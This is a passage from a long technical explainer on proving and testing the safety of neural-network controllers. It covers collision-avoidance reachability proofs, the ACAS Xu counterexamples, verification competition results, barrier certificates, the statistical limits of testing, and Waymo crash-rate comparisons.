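- A *Taylor model* is a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. For example, sin x differs from x − x³/6 by less than 0.0003 when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network.

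Tools can also divide the starting states into smaller sets and analyse each separately, which reduces the excess but multiplies the work.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) joins the controller and plant equations for all the steps into one large graph, instead of passing a set from one step to the next. It places flat upper and lower bounds around each curved equation, then applies the branch-and-bound method that works well for single networks, splitting either a ReLU or the range of a state variable. The bounds can therefore use the connection between the first state and the last. In the lane example, that would give x₃ = 0.125x₀ directly. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier tools, but its system moves in discrete steps, so its proofs do not cover the moments between them.

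### Guarantees for simplified collision-avoidance networks

Julian and Kochenderfer applied reachability to their own open-source systems, VCAS and HCAS. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verifier, ReluVal, to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. They then used the plant model to compute which cells the aircraft could be in one second later. They repeated this step until the aircraft could reach a near collision, defined as less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically, or until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. If the set stops changing first, further steps produce the same cells, so the guarantee has no time limit.

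For VCAS, with an intruder in level flight, the analysis used 653,600 cells, took about five and a half hours of processor time, and showed that no near collision was reachable. The guarantee also held when each acceleration in the plant model could be off by up to 5 feet per second squared, compared with a nominal acceleration of 12.2 for an ordinary climb or descent advisory. With errors that large, the smallest vertical separation when the aircraft met horizontally was 101 feet. The proof failed when the error could reach 6 feet per second squared.

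The proof for HCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but only with the ownship flying at 200 feet per second and turning at exactly the expected rate, and the intruder flying straight at 185 feet per second. The proof failed when the turn rates were allowed to vary even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then trained new networks on a table with a lower penalty for alerts. These networks remained provably safe with turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more often.

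Three other conditions defeated the proofs:

- *Pilot delay.* With a delay of three seconds, VCAS could reach a near collision through repeated reversals. A rule that blocked a second reversal restored the proof.
- *Sensing error.* With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, many HCAS cells allowed both "strong left" and "strong right", so the tool could not exclude endless reversals.
- *Equal speeds.* The method could not prove HCAS safe when both aircraft flew equally fast. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to the version that Christensen and colleagues used, in which the speeds are equal.

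A failed proof does not show that a system is unsafe, because the cells include behavior that the aircraft cannot produce. Finding an actual collision requires a different method.

### Unsafe encounters with the ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed all 45 early-prototype networks. They covered the full range of speeds, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. Their other assumptions favoured the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight.

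They worked backwards from the near collisions:

1. They added a step that rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and running it on each one replaces any analysis of its layers.
2. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 small sets.
3. For each set, they ran the plant equations backwards by one second. These equations are linear while an advisory is in force, so a star set represents the earlier states exactly.
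4. They ran the networks on the rounded earlier states and kept only those in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the near collision.
5. They repeated the last two steps until no states remained, or until they reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

A chain that reaches such a state is a complete encounter that ends in a near collision. Bak and Tran replayed the encounter on the original networks, without rounding. If the replay was safe, they made the grid finer and tried again. They proved that this procedure eventually produces either a proof for the rounded system or a real counterexample for the original one.

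It produced counterexamples, usually in less than a minute. They published four:

| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The network turns the ownship back into the path of an intruder coming from behind |
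| 964 | 1,198 | The network keeps ordering a right turn in the last few seconds, when stopping the turn would probably have avoided the near collision |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" as the intruder's bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees |

The encounter in the second row is the most worrying because the system caused the near collision. The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, and the published starting values imply that the aircraft would pass about 4,300 feet apart if both flew straight on. After seven seconds the network commands a weak right turn, and it keeps commanding right turns for most of the next minute. The aircraft end up 254 feet apart.

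This intruder flies at about 750 miles per hour and the ownship at 78, so such an encounter must be rare, but it lies within the range for which the designers trained the networks. The result is also compatible with the low collision rates in earlier simulations, because those rates are averages over typical encounters. When Bak and Tran simulated random encounters at equal altitude, they found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulations. In 150 million of these simulations, no near collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but their backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

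Bak and Tran proved safety for a restricted case. With the controlled aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system had no near collisions, and the proof took 32 minutes. The proof applies only to an aircraft that carries the rounding step as well as the networks. It also checks separation only once a second, so two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second could cross the whole near-collision zone, which is 1,000 feet wide, between checks. Bak and Tran say that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

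Speed explains much of the apparent contradiction between the findings for HCAS and ACAS Xu. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, as in the HCAS proof, their method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a counterpart to VNN-COMP, compares tools for closed-loop proofs every year. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows the computing times of three of these tools on some of the benchmarks.

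| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude of a rotating body | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | No answer | 67 s | 825 s |
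| Small four-rotor drone | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 58 minutes | No answer |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No answer | No result listed | No answer |

CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops. It needed almost an hour for the drone because it divided the starting states into 1,024 sets. Finding a violation usually takes less work than proving safety. Three tools needed at most seven seconds to show that the controller lets a simple aeroplane with 12 state variables leave its safe range.

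A system with few state variables can still be hard to verify. The docking spacecraft has only four, and its equations of motion are simple, yet nobody has solved this benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its curved safety limit, which allows a higher speed at a greater distance. The starting states also leave little margin, because the fastest, at the closest starting distance, is already within 2% of the limit.

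Robust training, which adjusts a controller's weights using whole sets of states instead of single points, can make closed-loop proofs much faster. For the navigation controller, it reduced CORA's time from 412 seconds to 2.3. Robust training therefore seems more worthwhile for closed-loop proofs than for proofs about the single outputs of small controllers, because those proofs are already fast.

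The "verified" results here often cover less than their benchmark names suggest. The cruise-control proof covers the first five seconds of one event, in which the car in front brakes from a known speed with a gap of 79 to 100 metres. CORA's successful result for balancing a pole on a cart, which is not in the table, uses starting ranges 40% as wide as specified for each of four variables, or less than 3% of the specified volume. JuliaReach proved the drone safe only when the ranges of all six uncertain starting values were 100 times narrower than specified. A reviewer has to compare the starting set in the proof with the one in the requirement.

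The VCAS benchmark in ARCH-COMP requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools analyzed only one fixed choice at each step, either the middle value or the worst one. Their algorithms also do not naturally handle switching between nine networks. *Hybrid zonotopes* suit this problem better because they restrict some factors to exactly −1 or 1, which lets one set contain several separate pieces, such as one for each advisory. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) applies them to the closed-loop VCAS system.

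Another tool, immrax, models the controller as responding continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, the controller for a single pendulum violates its requirement. The other three tools proved that the same network meets the requirement when it updates every 0.05 seconds, so a proof has to use the timing of the real system.

All the controllers in the competition have fewer than about 1,000 nodes. The set of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025, and the main change is that JuliaReach became faster.

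### Certificates that cover all future time

Reachability analysis usually covers only a limited period. A *certificate* is a function that assigns a number to each state and satisfies conditions that rule out danger at any later time.

A *Lyapunov function* V proves that a system settles at a target state. V must be zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease whenever the system is away from the target. For the lane controller with u = −0.5x, V = x² works because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. If these conditions hold only within some region, the guarantee covers the starting states from which the system cannot leave that region while V decreases.

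A *barrier function* B proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes as the closed-loop system moves, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third condition allows B to fall while it is above zero but not once it reaches zero. If B starts at or above zero, it therefore stays there, and the system never reaches an unsafe state.

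Suppose x is a car's offset from the lane centre in metres. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, more than 2 metres is unsafe, and the controller makes x change at the rate −0.5x. The function B = 1 − x² is at least 0 for all the starting states and negative for all the unsafe ones. Its rate of change is −2x × (−0.5x) = x², which is never negative, so B never falls below 0 and the car stays safe for all time. This proof does not require computing any reachable sets.

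The hard part is finding B. Developers often train a second network as the certificate, sometimes together with the controller. A *learner* adjusts the networks until the conditions hold at many sample states, and a *verifier* then looks for any state where they fail. If the learner proposes B = 9 − x² for the car, the verifier can return x = 2.5, where B is 2.75 even though the state is unsafe. The learner adds this counterexample to its training data and tries again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that the conditions hold for every state or the team runs out of time. If time runs out, the team still doesn't know whether the controller is safe, since a better certificate may exist.

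The sample states need not be representative, because the final proof covers every state. Once the loop succeeds, a reviewer can ignore how the certificate was found and check only the three conditions, the plant model and the verifier. That makes certificates attractive for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which have no labelled dataset for a reviewer to inspect.

The computation needed to check a certificate can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 10 points per variable has 1,000 points for a system with three variables and a trillion for one with 12. Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the certificate during operation, only around the states the vehicle is about to enter.

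Sometimes engineers can prove in advance which actions are safe, whatever controller chooses them. They then only have to show that each of the network's outputs is one of those actions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses this method for VCAS with intruders in level flight. It builds on an earlier proof about safe vertical manoeuvres and does not need to analyse the aircraft's motion and the network together.

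### Cameras in the loop

All these methods require a model of which inputs the network receives in each state. For a camera, that model would be an equation that turns the vehicle's position into a picture, and nobody can write one that covers every shadow and stain on a runway. Researchers have studied this problem with TaxiNet, an experimental network that helps to steer a taxiing aircraft. TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a simple controller steers using these two numbers.

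In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network, trained to produce plausible runway pictures from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few extra numbers that vary the picture's appearance. Together, the two networks form one network with few enough inputs for existing tools to analyse. The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards the centre.

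As in the taxiway benchmark at VNN-COMP, the proof holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. It gives no evidence about wet runways if the generator's training pictures contained none. The team therefore also tested how well the generator could reproduce real pictures, and the whole argument is only as strong as that test. A reviewer should ask for test results on pictures not used in training, reported separately for each kind of weather and light.

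*Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces both the camera and the network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position. These probabilities are calculated from a set of labelled pictures. Combining the table with a model of the aircraft gives the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway, rather than a guarantee that it will stay on it.

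This approach works for a network of any size, but the model draws a new error independently at each step. Real errors tend to persist from frame to frame, as with the stop signs that a network never recognises, so the true probability of leaving the taxiway could be much higher than the model predicts. The reviewer needs evidence from continuous recordings as well as separate pictures.

### Checking the plant model

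A closed-loop proof also depends on how accurately its equations describe the vehicle. Bak and Tran's proof for fast ownships assumes that the aircraft can start turning at 3 degrees per second immediately. In a level turn, the bank angle φ satisfies tan φ = vω/g, where v is the speed, ω the turn rate in radians per second and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, a turn at that rate needs a bank of about 58 to 63 degrees. The plant model is therefore least convincing at the speeds for which the proof succeeded, because the aircraft would need time to roll that far and many unmanned aircraft could not safely do so at all.

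Developers can allow for such errors by making the model less exact. Akinwande and colleagues add an unknown disturbance at every step and prove the property for all disturbances within a stated range. In the lane example, suppose worn steering delivers between 80% and 120% of the requested movement. With u = −0.5x, the next position is between 0.4x and 0.6x, so the car still returns to the centre. A reviewer can ask the team to widen the range until the proof fails. Julian and Kochenderfer widened it this way and found that VCAS could tolerate acceleration errors of about 40%, but the original HCAS networks had almost no margin. That would be a reason to reject the HCAS proof for a real aircraft.

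The team also has to show that the range is wide enough for the real vehicle. The direct way is to take recorded trips and compute all the next states that the model allows at each moment. If the recorded next state is outside that set, the model is wrong for those conditions, and the proof does not cover them. For example, if the lane model allows the car to be 0.4 to 0.6 metres from the centre and the recording shows 0.7, the team must find the cause or widen the range, and repeat the proof. It should not simply delete the point as an outlier.

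The recordings must be separate from the data the team used to fit the model, and must include the hardest conditions in the ODD, such as a full load, worn tyres or strong gusts. They should also include the delays and sensing errors of the actual equipment. Comparing the model with a more detailed simulator helps, but both may contain the same mistake.

Some environments are too uncertain for one fixed model. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables in currents its developers only partly know. The project combined closed-loop verification with model validation in simulation, and used reachability calculations during the mission to account for the uncertainty. When a vehicle relies on a fixed model, the safety claim should cover only the recorded conditions. If the fastest recorded turn was at 600 feet per second, a proof that extends to 1,200 depends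 on equations that nobody has compared with the aircraft above 600.

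## Measuring by test what cannot be proved

A closed-loop proof covers only what its plant model describes, and nobody can write inequalities for everything a camera network should recognise. Developers fill these gaps by running the system many times and estimating a failure rate from the failures they count. The strength of the claim depends on how many independent trials they run and how closely those trials match real operation.

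### The zero-failure rule

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ for small p. After 3/p trials, this chance is about 5%, and it is lower if the failure rate is higher than p. Engineers who see no failure in 3/p trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. The same rule works for hours or miles if failures occur independently and at a constant rate.

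| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 aircraft flying non-stop for a year |
| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours | One aircraft flying for about 342,000 years |
| A wrong turn causes a collision in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 encounters | 3 billion flight hours, at one encounter per 100,000 hours |
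| Fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph for 12.5 years |

The last row comes from *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), which used the US death rate of the time. One death during the test raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p, or 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to 6.3/p. Demonstrating a small improvement takes many more miles. If a car is really 20% safer than human drivers, its makers need to drive it roughly 13 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it is safer at all.

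### Why testing alone cannot show 10⁻⁹

Two papers from 1993 argue that no test plan can reduce these numbers for the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered combining several less reliable programs as a shortcut. If two programs each fail in one hour out of 30,000, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each program long enough to show its own failure rate, but they also have to show that the failures are independent, and measuring how often both programs fail together takes the same billions of hours as before. They can't safely assume independence either, because in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers working separately from the same specification produced programs that failed on the same inputs far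 more often than chance would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a reasonable person should believe after a successful test. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, then after t hours without failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of completing another 10,000 without failure is one half, and the chance of completing a billion hours is about one in 100,000. An assessor who believes the reliability is much higher than the test demonstrates must have had strong reasons for believing so before the test began.

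For conventional software, those reasons come from the DO-178C process. Its tracing and structural coverage provide much less evidence for a neural network, so testing has to fill a larger gap.

### What a test set says about a network

The zero-failure rule needs a perfect test result, and a vision network almost never gets one. When some answers are wrong, engineers can use *Hoeffding's inequality*. If the n test examples are independent, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most

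e^(−2nε²).

Setting this to 5% gives n = ln 20 / (2ε²), or about 1.5/ε². The team therefore needs about 1.5 million independent examples to know the error rate to within 0.001. If the network makes no mistakes, the zero-failure rule requires only 3,000 examples to show that its error rate is below 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where results vary most from one test to the next. Results vary much less when a network makes few errors, and more specialised formulas use this to reduce the number of examples needed.

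Both calculations require the team to choose the network before looking at the test data. Training data do not qualify, because training selected the network for doing well on them. A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The simplest version requires the measured and true error rates to be close for every network that training could have produced. If there are H such networks, the gap is at most

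√(ln(20H) / (2n)).

The image classifier VGGNet16 has 138 million weights and biases, so H is enormous. If each weight is a 32-bit number and the team trains on a million images, the formula gives a gap of at most 39, or 3,900 percentage points. Error rates can't exceed 100%, so this bound is true but *vacuous*. A network the size of those in ACAS Xu, trained on 120 million independent examples, would get a bound of 3.5 percentage points, which is meaningful but useless for a safety-critical function. Newer bounds replace ln H with subtler measures of a network's flexibility, but they are usually still too loose for large networks.

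The same formula applies when a team reuses a test set to choose between networks. If the team tries 1,000 networks on one set and keeps the best, H is 1,000, and it needs 3.3 times as many examples to support the same claim as it would for a single network.

EASA and Daedalean, the maker of the traffic detector, studied these bounds in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), published in two parts in 2020 and 2021. The first part uses a network that finds the runway in camera images, and EASA later made this landing system a worked example in its Concept Paper. CoDANN says the applicant has to bound the gap between known and new data, but that the theoretical bounds for deep networks are often too loose. In practice, most of the evidence therefore has to come from a large test set that the developers have kept separate. In such a set, 3,000 images from one landing approach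 would not count as 3,000 independent examples, because they all show the same runway in the same light.

### The assumption they all share

The zero-failure rule, Hoeffding's inequality and generalisation bounds all require the test examples to come from the same distribution as real operation, meaning that every situation must be as likely in the tests as on the road or in the air.

Suppose a car completes 3,000 test trips without failure, so its makers claim a failure rate below 0.1% per trip. None of the tests took place in snow, but 2% of customers' trips will. The test results are consistent with a network that fails on every snowy trip, so the real failure rate could be more than 20 times the claimed limit. More testing in dry weather would lower the claimed limit without making it more accurate. The makers have to test in snow, exclude snow from the ODD, or find other evidence about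 how the network performs there.

### Simulating rare events

A simulator can run millions of trips, and developers can make rare situations common in those trips. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close once in 10,000 encounters, and the controller crashes in 1% of these cases. The crash rate is one in a million encounters. To estimate it to within about 10%, the developers need to see around 100 crashes, which would take 100 million ordinary encounters. If they simulate only dangerous cut-ins, 10,000 runs are enough. They then divide the measured crash rate by 10,000 to account for how rare dangerous cut-ins are. This method is a simple form of *importance sampling*.

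The saving depends on the team knowing how often dangerous situations occur and which situations lead to crashes. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen once in 1,000 encounters, the true crash rate from cut-ins is ten times the estimate. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who runs a vehicle-testing centre at the University of Michigan, says that about 95% of the situations in which automated cars crash or disengage are routine for people. A team that concentrates on situations human drivers find hard could therefore miss most of the network's failures.

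Makers also need evidence that the simulator is accurate, and the new UN rules require them to provide it. Engineers can replay recorded trips and check that the simulated car brakes, slides and detects objects as the real one did. But most recordings show ordinary driving, while the safety claim depends on how the simulator behaves just before a crash. Track tests can supply some of the missing evidence. It helps to predict each test's result in the simulator first, because a team that adjusts the simulator afterwards can make it match almost any result.

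Simulation is better at exposing a poor system than at showing that a good one is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Even if a simulator exaggerated crashes several times over, the system would still be far less safe than a human driver. For a system with a crash rate close to the human rate, an error of that size would determine whether it appeared more or less safe than a human driver.

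### Starting from earlier evidence

*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets assessors count evidence the team had before testing, such as proofs or a record with similar products. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which no assessor can honestly supply. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only one or two statements about the failure rate and assumes the worst about everything else. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied it to road tests of automated vehicles in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (2020).

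Suppose the assessors want to show a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Before the tests, they are 90% confident that the true rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶. In the worst case consistent with that belief, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ and a 10% chance that it is just above 10⁻⁵, where it is unacceptable but hardest to detect. After T hours without failure, the odds in favour of the good case are

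9 × e^((10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁶)T).

The odds must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes about 83,000 hours of testing instead of 300,000. Assessors who start with 95% confidence need no testing, but those who start with 50% need 327,000 hours, so their prior belief does not reduce the testing needed.

The method shows how much of the conclusion comes from the prior belief, but it cannot justify that belief. A proof that a network never gives one particular wrong output hardly supports 90% confidence in the whole vehicle. For a target of 10⁻⁹, assessors with the same 90% confidence in a rate ten times lower would still need 830 million hours.

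### Near misses and prediction intervals

Near misses happen much more often than crashes, so they give usable numbers sooner. To convert them into a crash rate, engineers need to know how many near misses there are for each crash. They usually know this ratio only for human drivers, and a network can fail differently. For example, a network that overreacts might have many near misses and few crashes, while one that occasionally fails to detect a lorry might have few near misses before it hits one.

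Crash records from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, show how unreliable such a ratio can be. In the company's comparison, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one that causes a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars have had about 60. Some of the difference may come from how the two sets of records define an injury. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted ten serious ones, when there were three, but it could as easily have predicted too few.

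*Conformal prediction* measures the uncertainty of individual outputs. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. The team runs it on 999 labelled examples, sorts the errors by size and finds that the 990th smallest is 4 metres. The team then gives each new estimate a margin of plus or minus 4 metres. If a new example comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th among all the errors, so the true distance falls within the margin at least 99% of the time. The method works for any network and could supply the limit on sensing error that a closed-loop proof needs.

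However, the 99% is an average over all conditions. If 5% of the examples are in fog, all the misses could be among them, and the interval would then be correct only 80% of the time in fog. Very high reliability is also as hard to achieve as before, because an interval with a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ needs about a billion labelled examples.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to turn measurements like these into a pass or fail decision. An authority first publishes an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of input disturbances ε that the system must withstand. The developer then estimates an upper limit on the failure rate, and the system passes if that limit is no higher than δ. The test treats the network as a black box, so an outside body can run it without seeing the weights.

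The second stage uses a tool called RoMA. It makes many random changes of at most ε to one image and records the highest score that the network gives to any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to fit one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest. A companion tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many images and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality. On ACAS Xu networks, RoMA came within 1% of the true probabilities in under 16 minutes, while an exact method took hours to calculate them.

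That accuracy may be enough to compare two networks, but Levy and Perl propose a limit of 10⁻⁹ for an automatic emergency braking system. On a normal curve, an outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁹ is six standard deviations from the average, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data. If one change in a million makes the network behave quite differently, a test of 1,000 random changes will miss it 99.9% of the time, and the results will still fit the curve.

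The Hoeffding margin is an even bigger obstacle. Levy and Perl say that developers can calculate the required sample size in advance for δ = 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, but do not give the result. Even if the test finds no failures, the formula requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images per second. Their braking example reports neither a sample size nor a measured failure rate, so it illustrates the procedure but does not show that any system can pass it.

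The scheme also measures the wrong quantity for the claim. The limit of 10⁻⁹ is per hour of operation, but the test gives a probability per disturbed image, and a camera running at 30 frames per second records 108,000 images an hour. The test starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian it always misses never counts as a failure. When the scores do not fit a normal curve, developers may narrow ε until they do. Levy and Perl propose marking the excluded conditions as uncertified, but the car will still meet them on the road.

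The first stage is the stronger part of the proposal. A published limit would stop a developer from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results, and any changed system would have to pass the same test again. The statistics would also be manageable with a limit of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ for one well-defined type of error.

### What robotaxi crash data can settle

Waymo is the only US operator of driverless cars that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate crash rates. Its *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, close to the distance in the RAND calculation. The page compares crashes over those miles with police records of human drivers' crashes on similar roads in the same cities, excluding motorways, and adjusts for the districts where Waymo's cars drive most.

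| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals allow only for chance variation in those counts, not for errors in the human figures. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report, but that percentage is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. The last row may also be missing some serious crashes, because Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Adding three more crashes to that row would still leave a reduction of about 90%.

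A large percentage reduction can be weak evidence if few crashes were expected. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so zero crashes is strong evidence. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and an operator no better than the human average would have a 15% chance of having none.

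The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covered 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, so the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The study had too few crashes to settle some narrower questions, such as how Waymo compares on crashes involving cyclists. There were three of these, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 62% lower than that of human drivers to 3.7 times as high.

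How much safer Waymo's cars appear than human drivers depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark is higher partly because it allows for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy districts, whereas the IIHS figure covers a wider area that includes Oakland. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is about half even the lower benchmark, so its cars do seem to have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

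Insurance claims show a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Zipper that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. This weakens the injury comparison, but Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its airbag figures show a similar reduction.

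The companies also write the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues relied on. Jang had a language model read such descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage suggested that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7. Human readers may do better, but the finding that Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles 91% less often depends on the same kind of text and on two crashes.

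Another objection is that the average human driver is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in the UN and UK rules. Nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated. A study by Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans instead compared Waymo with New York's professional drivers and concluded that Waymo had 1.5 times their rate of serious crashes. The researchers have since retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), which reported the result. The analysis also counted only three Waymo crashes, too few to establish a difference of that size. In one of them, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of stopped cars, one of which bumped an empty Waymo, according to *Are Waymos Really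 More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026).

There is not yet enough data to tell whether Waymo's death rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers. By January 2026 its cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, although the company was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that this is a higher rate than the national average of one death per 80 million miles. But with only two events, the true rate could be anywhere from 85% below that average to 4.5 times above it. The comparison is also unfair to Waymo, because the national figure includes the miles of every vehicle, while a fatal crash between a Waymo and another car is divided by Waymo's miles alone. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Koopman estimates that a clear answer will take about 2 billion miles, which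 Waymo is more than eight years from reaching at its current pace of 4 million miles a week.

The current data therefore support the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes involving injury, serious injury or airbag deployment than average human drivers on city streets in these places. They do not support the same claim for deaths, motorways, snow or other companies' cars.

### What a software update does to the evidence

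All these totals combine miles from many software versions. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each comparison, and that recent miles already dominate because the fleet has grown. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since the new version could be much worse than the last.

Resetting the mileage count to zero after a change would discard useful evidence, because most of the system usually stays the same. But the team has to justify counting the old miles, for instance by showing which parts changed and repeating the tests that the change could affect. This is harder after retraining, which can change every weight.

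Waymo's fleet is large enough to check some claims about a new software version quickly. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the zero-failure rule, 14 million miles without one would show that the new version is better. The whole fleet covers that distance in less than four weeks. The same test for deaths needs 275 million miles, or about 16 months, and Waymo will probably have changed the software again by then. In both cases passengers and other road users bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, so Waymo needs other evidence to justify releasing the update.

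The problem is worse for the rarest failures. Suppose one update in a million introduces an error that causes a catastrophic failure every 100 hours. Averaged over all updates, such errors alone add 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, ten times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

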